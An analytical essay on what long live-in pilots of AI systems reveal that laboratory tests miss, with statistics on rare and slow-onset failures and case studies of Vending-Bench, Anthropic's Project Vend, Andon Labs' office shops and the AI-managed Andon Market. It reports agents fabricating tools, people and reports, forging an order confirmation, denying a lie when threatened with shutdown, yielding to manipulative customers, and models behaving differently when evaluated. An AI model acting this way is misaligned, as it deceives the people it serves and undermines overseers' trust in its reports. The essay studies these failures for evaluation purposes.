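# What long live-in pilot deployments of AI reveal that laboratory evaluations miss

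## Live-in pilots and laboratory tests

A live-in pilot is a trial in which an AI system stays in a home, vehicle, workplace or care setting for weeks or months, and the people there use it for their own purposes. For example, a family decides whether to run the robot vacuum that day, or a customer decides what to ask an AI shopkeeper. A laboratory evaluation is a test in which the evaluator picks the tasks, setting and duration, whether or not it happens in a laboratory. The term covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), simulations, and single sessions in which a volunteer tries the system while a researcher watches.

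Developers rely on laboratory evaluations when deciding whether to release a system because tests on chosen tasks are quick, cheap and easy for anyone to repeat. These tests still miss some failures that are rare or that appear only after a delay, and a trial that is good at catching one kind can be useless for catching the other.

All three levels of a pilot chatbot evaluation by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, count as laboratory evaluations, including the one called field testing. In model testing, each application was given a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to break its rules, and in field testing, people used it in what NIST calls realistic settings. But the field testers came for single sessions. Apart from a warm-up chat on a topic of their choice, they worked on assignments, such as planning a meal around a dietary restriction, and then filled in a questionnaire.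 One question was how likely they were to cook the meal, whereas a live-in pilot would show whether they cooked it.

Even this small step towards realism changed the results. NIST's example risk scores run up to 10, with higher scores worse. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 2.36 with field testers, while a meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 2.80. The fixed lists had only five travel prompts and eight meal prompts, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, the results suggest that a fixed list can make a system look either safer or riskier than it is when ordinary people use it.

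### What each kind of test gives up

The laboratory's great advantage is that an evaluator can give a system the same task thousands of times and change one thing at a time. With robots, this depends on someone resetting the scene, for example by putting a dropped cup back on the table. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that real attempts take equipment and human effort, and that a failed attempt can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. In a family's kitchen, the cup stays on the floor and the next task starts from there, and nobody can rerun the same day to see whether the robot would drop it again.

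A laboratory also makes comparison easy, since researchers can give two systems identical questions. A pilot in ten homes can't show what would have happened without the robot unless the researchers recruit a second group of homes that go without one. An easier substitute is to record a baseline before the robot arrives. For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave Roomba robot vacuums to 30 households around Atlanta and followed them for six months. They visited every home about a week before delivery to record how the family already cleaned. That supports a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker than a comparison group because households change for other reasons too.

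Live-in pilots are also hard to observe. A chatbot benchmark records every word, but Sung and colleagues ruled out video as too intrusive and difficult, and instead asked people to keep a log with a camera or scrapbook. Only one person in the first four households logged anything, so the researchers dropped the idea. One household would not let them upstairs, where it used the robot most. The study took 149 home visits over more than a year. By comparison, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 100,000 test queries from a single prompt.

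Live-in pilots test systems in more realistic conditions and for longer than laboratory evaluations do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, describe the things that disrupt robots in homes: clutter, steps, pets, visitors, and light that changes through the day. They want evaluators to measure false alarms per day, the time a system takes to recover from a fault, and the workload it puts on staff. An hour's demonstration gives poor estimates of all three. They also show that real settings differ. A care home usually has staff on site who can learn to reset a stuck robot, while someone living alone may wait a long time for help, so a robot that does well in a care home may still fail in a private flat.

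Fields differ a good deal in what they count as a long evaluation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives one week as its example of a long-term evaluation. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) reports that most evaluations of navigation aids for blind people still last only a few hours.

### Failures that are rare

Suppose a home robot has a 1% chance, on each day of use, of getting stuck somewhere it cannot leave without help. One robot in use for one day makes one unit-day. If the days are independent of each other, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in n unit-days is

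P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the chance that a robot fails on a given day, so (1 − p) is the chance that it gets through the day without failing, and (1 − p)^n is the chance of no failures in n robot-days. Testing ten robots for one day gives n = 10 and a 9.6% chance of detecting the failure. Testing the same ten robots for 28 days gives n = 280 and a 94% chance.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots, with queries in place of days. Jones and colleagues note that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Some queries are more likely than others to draw out the bad behaviour, so their formula multiplies a separate (1 − p) for each query. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) more simply multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries, and reports that models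 with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures at scale.

Rarity alone is a weak reason to test a system in people's homes, because a laboratory can run more tests or extrapolate from the ones it has run. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each query in a small test set is to produce the bad behaviour, take the ten riskiest, fit a straight line to them on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are rough, but they are useful to a developer who would otherwise see no failures and conclude that there were none.

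The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that data from a beta test can reduce the mismatch but cannot account for changes over time.

A trial with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If p is the chance of a failure on any one unit-day and n is the number of unit-days, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest p that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. This limit, the top of a 95% confidence interval, is roughly 3/n when n is above 30, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the rule to Hanley and recommends it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For 280 unit-days without a failure,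 the limit is 3/280, or about 1.1% a day. A month without failures in the trial is therefore consistent with a rate that would produce about eleven failures a day across a thousand homes.

Even that figure is too generous, because days in one home are not independent. They have the same floor plan, rug, cat and people. If the robot copes with the rug on Monday, it will probably cope on Tuesday, so Tuesday adds less information than a day in a different home would.

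Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to families of similar test prompts:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In a home trial, m is the number of days per home and ρ (rho) measures how alike those days are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective sample size is the number of unit-days divided by the design effect. With 28 days per home and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.7, so 280 unit-days carry about as much information as 76 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1.1% to about 4% a day. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when results within a group of related benchmark questions are perfectly correlated, the group amounts to a single observation. If the days within each home were perfectly correlated, ten homes would give ten observations, and the upper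 limit would be 26%.

Researchers can't estimate ρ from a trial without failures, because ρ measures how much failures cluster. They have to assume a value or use one from another trial.

### Failures that need time

Some failures cannot happen on the first day of use, so observing more first days will not reveal them. Onset time is how long a system must be in use before a given failure can appear. For example, a battery wears out over time, and a user who checked every answer in the first week stops checking in the third. An AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as email and payments) accumulates more records than fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

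In the Roomba study, Sung and colleagues saw little change between the second month and the sixth in how often people used the robot or who used it, but people reported more technical problems over that period. A two-month trial would have shown the cleaning routine fairly accurately but understated the robot's technical problems.

If a failure has a 1% chance per day from day 14 onwards and no chance before that, testing 280 new robots for one day each cannot catch it. Testing ten robots for 28 days uses the same 280 unit-days but has a 78% chance of catching it, because each robot spends 15 days at risk, for a total of 150 unit-days.

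A third kind of failure, which depends on the home, also bears on whether longer trials are better. Suppose it has a 10% chance of occurring each day in one home in ten, perhaps those with a certain kind of threshold, and never occurs in the others. The average across homes is still 1% a day. The table gives the probability that a trial catches each kind of failure at least once, for four ways of dividing the same 280 unit-days.

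| Trial | 1% a day everywhere | 1% a day, from day 14 only | 10% a day in one home in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 units for 1 day | 94% | 0% | 94% |
| 20 units for 14 days | 94% | 18% | 80% |
| 10 units for 28 days | 94% | 78% | 63% |
| 1 unit for 280 days | 94% | 93% | 10% |

The first column doesn't depend on how the days are arranged. The other two favor opposite arrangements, because slow failures require long trials while failures that depend on the place require trials in many places. A single shop or café is near the bottom row, however long it stays open. It can reveal slow failures that no benchmark would reach, but it is a poor guide to how often other shops would have them.

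Onset time also undermines the rule of three. The limit of 1.1% a day was calculated from all 280 unit-days. For the failure that starts on day 14, only 150 of those unit-days count, which raises the limit to 2%. A 28-day trial with no failures sets no limit on a failure that starts on day 29.

An evaluator who knows why a failure takes time to appear can often skip the wait, by fitting a worn battery or by starting an AI agent with three weeks of accumulated records in its files. Such shortcuts cost far less than a month in someone's house, and where they work they are the better test, but someone has to guess the cause in advance. Live-in pilots are therefore most justified for failures nobody has guessed and for those that arise as people slowly adjust to a machine, which is hard to reproduce in a short laboratory session.

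### Novelty and the effect of being watched

The novelty effect is a change in behaviour or opinion that comes from a system's newness and fades with use. Drawing on earlier work with robots in schools and offices, Sung and colleagues estimated that routines take at least about two months to settle, though they expected the figure to differ for other robots and chores. The time also varied between homes, and one household began using its Roomba regularly only in the fifth month, after taking it to a holiday cottage.

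First-day ratings of an AI tool can be too high because the tool is new, or too low because it takes practice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns of the novelty effect, but the longitudinal study it cites as an example found that a writing aid built as a chain of linked AI steps was more useful in the long term. The effect of a tool also doesn't always fade smoothly. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) followed 31 people for 28 days as they used AI self-modeling, which encourages exercise by making its long-term consequences vivid and personal. Their gains sped up early and then levelled off, even as they grew used to the intervention. Researchers could not have seen this pattern in a single session, without comparing early and late weeks.

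Software is more likely than a vacuum cleaner to change during a pilot. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* notes that novelty effects are strongest just after a system arrives or someone modifies it. If a developer updates the model halfway through a four-week trial, the novelty effect may restart, and the last two weeks would then resemble the first two.

*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that, over time, people also learn a system, customise it, use it in ways its designers never intended, or give it up. It is a workshop proposal that argues for long studies but offers no empirical test. Its argument matters for failures because a repurposed system is doing a job that nobody evaluated it for. A month may also be too short for some of these changes to appear. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*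 (2026) relates people's motives for using AI to problematic use a year later.

The observation effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is studying them, is a separate distortion. In the Roomba homes it showed up as guilt. One household had run the robot only a couple of times in two months and, when the researchers asked why, talked about how much more they should have used it. Others who rarely used their robots tended to say they used them, but couldn't describe how. Another participant, whose robot broke down, wrote angrily that the researchers must have given everyone a machine "preprogrammed to fail". They hadn't; they had only asked her to try fixing it first, because they wanted to see how people cope with trouble.

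At the end of the study, Sung and colleagues asked all participants whether it had made them feel obliged to use the robot, and none said yes. That answer carries little weight, since people who feel guilty towards a researcher are unlikely to admit it to that researcher. One participant gave better evidence when she said she had forgotten where the robot came from until the team rang to arrange the last visit. If such forgetting is common, long trials weaken the observation effect as well as the novelty effect, whereas both are at full strength in a single supervised session.

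Some AI models can also tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press notice for the international review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

### Which trials to compare

A pilot is most informative when it can be compared with a shorter test of the same kind of system, because the comparison shows what the extra weeks added. Each case below is paired with such a test. The first is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its office. It is followed by AI managers of a public shop and a café, robots in private homes and care homes, partly automated cars that people drove for a month, advice systems in clinics, and a chatbot that people talked to every day for four weeks. Most of these systems are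 older than the models of late 2026, so a failure in one of them is a reason to check newer systems for the same failure, but only weak evidence that they have it.

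## Claude runs the office shop

Anthropic's office shop grew out of a simulation called *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which language models ran a vending machine for months of simulated time. Each job in the simulation is easy, and Backlund and Petersson wanted to know whether a model could keep doing them for a long time without going off course. They founded Andon Labs, the AI safety company that later ran the real shop with Anthropic.

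### The simulated machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It finds wholesalers online, emails them and orders stock. A second AI agent, standing in for a human worker, fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o picks a reference price, a normal level of sales and a sensitivity to price. The program then adjusts the day's sales for the agent's price, the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer. So simulated customers can choose whether to buy a drink, but they can't haggle, complain or ask for something that isn't in the machine.

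The agent has access to only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word), but it can save anything else in notes. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs take five to ten hours of real time, and OpenAI's o3-mini lasted 222 simulated days. An evaluator can therefore observe a failure that takes three simulated months to develop by running the test overnight.

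The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours.

| Who ran the machine | Mean net worth | Worst run | Simulated days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
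| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model failed in at least one run.

The collapse usually started with a small mistake about time. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent treated the goods as delivered and ordered a restock. The restock failed because the goods came later in the day. A person would have checked again later. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent declared the business closed, saw that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. The simulation wasn't programmed to send a reply from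 the FBI, so the agent's messages got stranger. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had cheated it. It then wrote to the supplier every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second and threats of "total nuclear legal intervention". In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

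The evidence that the models stopped selling because their memory filled up is weak. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its own filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the date memory filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. But nine averages can't rule much out, and GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Backlund recalled the lesson differently, saying that very full context windows broke the models.

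### From the simulation to a fridge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the real shop, a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout, in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed it. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices, send emails and keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. The emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesalers.

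Backlund told Latent Space that he and Petersson built the real shop by reusing almost the same code as the simulation and replacing the simulated parts, which Petersson said took about three days. This makes the two an unusually good pairing of a laboratory evaluation with a live one, although the model had changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7. The big difference was that customers could now talk to the agent through Slack, the office messaging service. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson names this as the main reason the real shop did worse.

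The founders had expected Claudius to study its sales figures and replace slow-selling snacks with popular ones. But Anthropic's staff wanted to order odd things over Slack, and most of the shop's failures came from those conversations.

### Phase one: cheap cubes and returning discounts

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth as covering 36 days, from 13 March to 17 April 2025. Anthropic gives exact dates for only one failure, so the timing of the others is partly guesswork.

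One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Others wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. *What Is Claude?*, a 2026 New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus, reports that cube sales on one day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. Claudius also failed to spot good deals. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, by 45 cents, on a citrus fruit.

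The simulation had given a mild warning about prices, since GPT-4o mini sold more items there than the human did but charged too little to profit. The simulation could not have shown an agent inventing a quote for an unfamiliar product, because the simulated customers never asked for one. Lewis-Kraus places the cube craze after the events of 1 April, which would put it about three weeks into the trial, but I doubt the model had to run that long before it would make this mistake.

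Claude could have made the same mistake on the first day if anyone had asked it for a tungsten cube, but customers took weeks to think of asking for one.

The invented payment account has a similar explanation. Customers paid for special orders through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account that didn't exist. Anthropic doesn't report when this began or how long it lasted. The failure doesn't take time to develop, since a customer only has to ask how to pay. The simulation couldn't reveal it because money from sales arrived in the machine automatically. Backlund told Latent Space that even in the real shop, the designers never meant people to place orders, and the Venmo account came about because people did so anyway.

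Claudius's handling of discounts is the best argument for a longer trial. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes and cutting prices it had already quoted. Some made up their own codes, and Lewis-Kraus reports that one got 100% off. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes. Within days it was offering them again. An evaluator who watched only the session in which Claudius agreed would probably have marked the problem as solved.

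Anthropic suggests two possible causes, which would need different fixes. If Claudius lost track of its decision, a better record of past decisions would help. But if its training as a helpful assistant made it give in to whoever asked, it could read that record and still give in. The evidence from phase one doesn't distinguish between them. In *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Backlund said that the agent usually resisted tricks of one or two messages, but that stories people built up over ten or more messages always worked. A laboratory could test that in an afternoon by running long conversations.

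Not all Claude models are excessively generous. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the much newer Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of a later, competitive version of the simulation.

### The agent that claimed to be a person

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking company. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

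When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to normal. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the episode lasted more than 36 hours, starting in one conversation with Backlund and spreading to Claudius's conversations with customers. A test that opens a fresh chat for every user would have missed that spread.

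Nobody knows what set it off. Backlund recalled that his short, casual messages had drawn complaints about unprofessional communication. Anthropic notes that parts of the setup were deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack when its instructions said email. Petersson guesses that the agent recovered because the imaginary meeting happened to put words into its context that cancelled out the earlier ones.

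Much of this had already happened in the simulation, where agents also built on a false belief, turned against their suppliers and appealed to the authorities. One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also recovered without help. After hundreds of useless messages, it began narrating its own story, noticed the date on a delivery email and went back to selling. But Backlund and Petersson describe no run in which an agent claimed to have a body.

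The episode began on the 19th day of Anthropic's chart, but one episode in one shop is too little evidence to tell whether the failure took time to develop. If the risk were the same every day, one episode in 36 days would fit a daily rate anywhere from under 0.1% to more than 14%, and the episode could just as easily have happened in the first week. A simple test would be to start several copies of the agent with Claudius's notes from 30 March, and several with empty notes, and see which ones go wrong. Anthropic doesn't report trying this, and says only that one example is no basis for predicting an economy full of such agents.

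### Phase two: better tools and a lenient boss

In December 2025 Anthropic published a sequel with the same main title, *Project Vend*. It reports that the shop had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. The shop had also added a second machine in San Francisco and locations in New York and London.

Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. The prompt now required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes went up and its promised deliveries got slower, but both became more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what Claudius had paid for each item, which directly addressed the problem of selling below cost. Customer-management software kept track of orders and past dealings. A tool for creating payment links let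 Claudius collect money before it bought anything, and presumably meant it no longer had to remember an account name.

These changes are plausible fixes for the failures of phase one, but Anthropic can't say how much each contributed, because the model improved over the same period and the team kept changing the setup. Testing the old model with the new tools, or the new model with the old tools, would have helped to separate the effects.

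The least successful addition was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which served as chief executive. The team wanted it to pressure Claudius to make money. It set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it and ask it to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, so an evaluation that measured only those two things would have rated it a success.

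The generosity had mostly moved from discounts to refunds and store credits. Seymour Cash turned down more than 100 requests to go easy on a customer but approved about eight times as many. Store credits doubled and refunds tripled, and a refund loses the shop more than a discount because it gives up the whole price. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. Even the fall in discounts is hard to credit to Seymour Cash alone, because employees had begun to tire of asking for them. This is another case of the novelty effect, which here made the system look better over time.

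Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour Cash, the chief executive, had the same weaknesses as Claudius, its employee. In a typical exchange, Backlund told Latent Space, Seymour Cash started out strict, Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation, and after some back and forth they agreed on an exception. Petersson's theory is that after hours of conversation the agents' context holds mostly their own messages, and they drift back towards acting like the helpful assistant they were trained to be. If so, a short test would have shown Seymour Cash only at its strictest.

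Some mornings the staff found that the two agents had been talking all night, in capital letters and emojis, about "eternal transcendence". One message gave the session's length as 12 hours and 47 minutes. Vending-Bench could not have revealed this behavior because it had no pair of equal agents, but Anthropic notes that its published tests of Claude 4 had already shown a similar drift into spiritual talk. In the shop, the drift began within hours, and firmer prompts eventually stopped it.

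A separate agent for designing T-shirts and other merchandise worked better, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of labour helped. By the 2026 Latent Space interview, newer Sonnet models had also divided the other work, with Seymour Cash handling new projects and Claudius handling daily requests. Backlund said Claudius had also become better at not quoting prices that were too low.

The agents still made many bad decisions in phase two. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project team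 had to reverse this. Exposing these mistakes took people who thought of the right situations rather than months of use, and a simulation with scripted customers includes only the situations its designers think of. When employees' attempts to test the shop slowed down, Anthropic handed it to reporters at the Wall Street Journal for a new round.

### Seven machines and 500 users

Andon Labs' *Safety Report*, published in August 2025 between Anthropic's two posts, covers a wider set of shops. The company had placed seven machines in the offices of AI firms and similar companies, where more than 500 people used them. The machines ran on six language models and took in over $14,000. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

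The most expensive idea was a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 priced everything at $1. It accepted a $1 order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer asked for a thousand of them. The agent first read this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. After the customer told it to redo the calculation, it agreed to $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised during the Happy Hour would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. After someone questioned whether the plan was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders.

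Vending-Bench had shown nothing like this, again because its customers couldn't talk. The report doesn't say how long the machine had been running, but the credit deal took only a few messages. Continued use does seem to have affected the agent in one way. A customer had earlier persuaded it to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent was trying harder to raise those scores than to make a profit. A test that starts from a clean state would not include such effects from earlier customers.

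Several agents also made things up when questioned. One running on GPT-5 said it had a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and stopped before payment, but no such script existed. When asked for details, it gave a name and a list of inputs. When Backlund accused it of lying and raised the possibility of a shutdown, it offered to stop using the script but never admitted that it didn't exist. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team of four named people and a safety inspection report. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent that had emailed itself a fake order confirmation and forwarded it as proof of a purchase.

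Andon Labs says that in practically all the deception it found, an agent invented something to please the person asking. This kind of deception had not appeared in the simulation, although the agents there often held false beliefs about deliveries. It took very little time to appear, since the agent told the shopping-cart story within one conversation. A laboratory could look for this failure by asking agents about tools and documents they don't have.

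Extreme language is the failure that the simulation predicted best. In one real shop, customers were asking for refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could pay, and the staff responded slowly. The chief executive agent's reasoning filled with capital letters about a "nuclear" payment crisis, and it created many useless notes and tasks. Haiku had used much the same vocabulary against its imaginary supplier six months earlier. Andon Labs says that such language seems to grow over time, especially when agents talk to each other, and that in bad cases they stop using their tools efficiently, but it gives no measurements of the growth. The log from the refund crisis includes a complaint about a wait of just over 30 minutes, so the language may become extreme quickly once something has gone wrong.

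The prompt partly explains the chief executive's grand language. The report lists "empire" among the worrying words, but Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that they had instructed the agent to build a vending empire. Haiku's "nuclear" threats are better evidence of a tendency in the models, since Haiku was running an ordinary vending machine. Andon Labs saw no agent act on such language by refusing a shutdown or collecting sensitive information.

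### How far the results can be trusted

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Andon Labs, which built the agents, stocked the shelves, played the wholesalers and monitored the results. It earns its money from the AI companies whose models it tests. Petersson called that position tricky and said he didn't know how it subconsciously affected the company's judgement. In the same interview, he said the monitoring had so far found nothing concerning, shortly before Backlund described the forged order confirmation. Lewis-Kraus provides a useful outside account of phase one, but no outsider has published a full set of logs.

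The staff also intervened often, so the trials show more clearly what the agents attempted than what would have happened without intervention. A human reviewer blocked an email offering to license algorithms from MIT on behalf of a vending machine business. A customer copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person still had to approve purchases. Staff and friendly customers also reminded agents to think about profit, which Andon Labs found effective. Without those reminders, the losses would probably have been larger. But the refund crisis began because the staff were slow, and prompt help might have prevented it.

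The customers were unusual too. Many worked at AI companies and tried to trick the agents every day. That is good for finding weaknesses, but it makes the shops a poor guide to how the agents would run an ordinary vending machine.

There was no control group. The only human shopkeeper was one person who played the simulation for five hours, and nobody ran a real fridge while handling as many Slack messages. A person would surely not have sold a Cybertruck for $1, but might well have lost money on tungsten cubes. Andon Labs could also have left one of its seven machines on the old setup for comparison while it improved the others. Neither company reports how many days each machine ran or how many conversations it handled, so readers can't calculate how often any of these failures occurs.

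## AI managers of a public shop and a café

After the office shops, Andon Labs opened two public businesses in April 2026, a boutique in San Francisco called Andon Market and a coffee shop in Stockholm called Andon Café. Each has an AI agent as its manager and people as its staff. The agents therefore had to hire employees and supervise them for months, which Claudius, the manager in Project Vend, never did.

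The nearest laboratory evaluation, Vending-Bench, covers that job poorly. For example, the AI helper that fills its vending machine doesn't work shifts, so lateness never arises.

### Opening Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave its agent, Luna, $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Attendants do the physical work, and reporters visiting for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found them greeting customers and restocking shelves.

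Luna made some odd mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them out on the shop floor. It chose a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because of a confusing location menu on the review site Yelp. It also couldn't reproduce its logo, a moon face, consistently, so the mural and each piece of merchandise had a slightly different version. An evaluator could have found mistakes like these in an afternoon by asking an agent to fit out an imaginary shop, since none of them depends on how long the agent has been working.

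The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reports instead that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening. In either version, this early failure was obvious because a shop can't serve anyone without staff, but the next document to go missing caused no such alarm.

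### The attendance policy

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, the handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal if the lateness continued.

One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Since only six shifts were on time, the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If the first three fell within 30 days, the handbook required a formal warning before the tenth shift. Once, when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna logged six of the 17 late arrivals. Poor record-keeping is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since six logged cases were already twice the number the handbook required for a warning.

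Luna responded gently. Over several months it gave escalating warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. NBC Palm Springs' *AI may be in charge but its performance review says needs improvement* (2026) summarises a television discussion that described Luna as never criticising workers for lateness. The warnings contradict that, but the discussion also described Luna as approving every request for time off, which fits the picture of a lenient boss.

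Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* attributes the tolerance partly to the handbook dropping out of Luna's working memory. Luna could find the handbook when told to look, but nothing in the daily messages gave it a reason to. Andon Labs regards this as typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge and acting unprompted.

### Who fired the employee

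Headlines in August 2026 announced that an AI had fired a person for the first time. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) quotes a company post in which Andon Labs made the same claim, qualified with "to our knowledge", and admitted that it had reminded Luna to act.

An Andon Labs staff member asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended a formal warning. When the staff member told it that the employee had already received warnings, Luna recommended dismissal (Scottish Legal News, *And finally… misanthropic*). People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the employee the news in a conversation, so a human did this (Pirate Wires, *The first human fired by AI*, 2026).

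Both of Luna's recommendations follow the handbook, given the information it had. A formal warning was the correct next step when Luna had no record of earlier warnings, and dismissal was correct once it learned of them. This suggests that Luna's main problem was missing information. But whether an employee is "still a good fit" is a leading question, and a model trained to be helpful may instead have gone along with what its owner seemed to want. Andon Labs could distinguish between these explanations by giving copies of Luna the record of a punctual employee and asking the same question, or by hinting that the late employee deserved another chance.

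That test would take minutes, and so would testing the dismissal itself by giving a model the handbook and the attendance record and asking what to do. But it took months to reveal the long stretch in which Luna did not apply its own rule. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna had earlier written that it could technically fire people but would work with them first if their performance became an issue. An evaluator who relied on that answer would have expected Luna to be patient but eventually act. Luna was patient, but there is no sign that it would have acted without the reminder.

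Petersson, the Andon Labs co-founder, told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. That is plausible, but no human ran a similar shop for comparison, and many human managers also put off firing people.

It isn't clear which model made the recommendation, because The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. If Andon Labs had changed the model by then, the agent neglecting the handbook was, for part of that time, not the one that had written it.

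### Two weeks to buy two mugs

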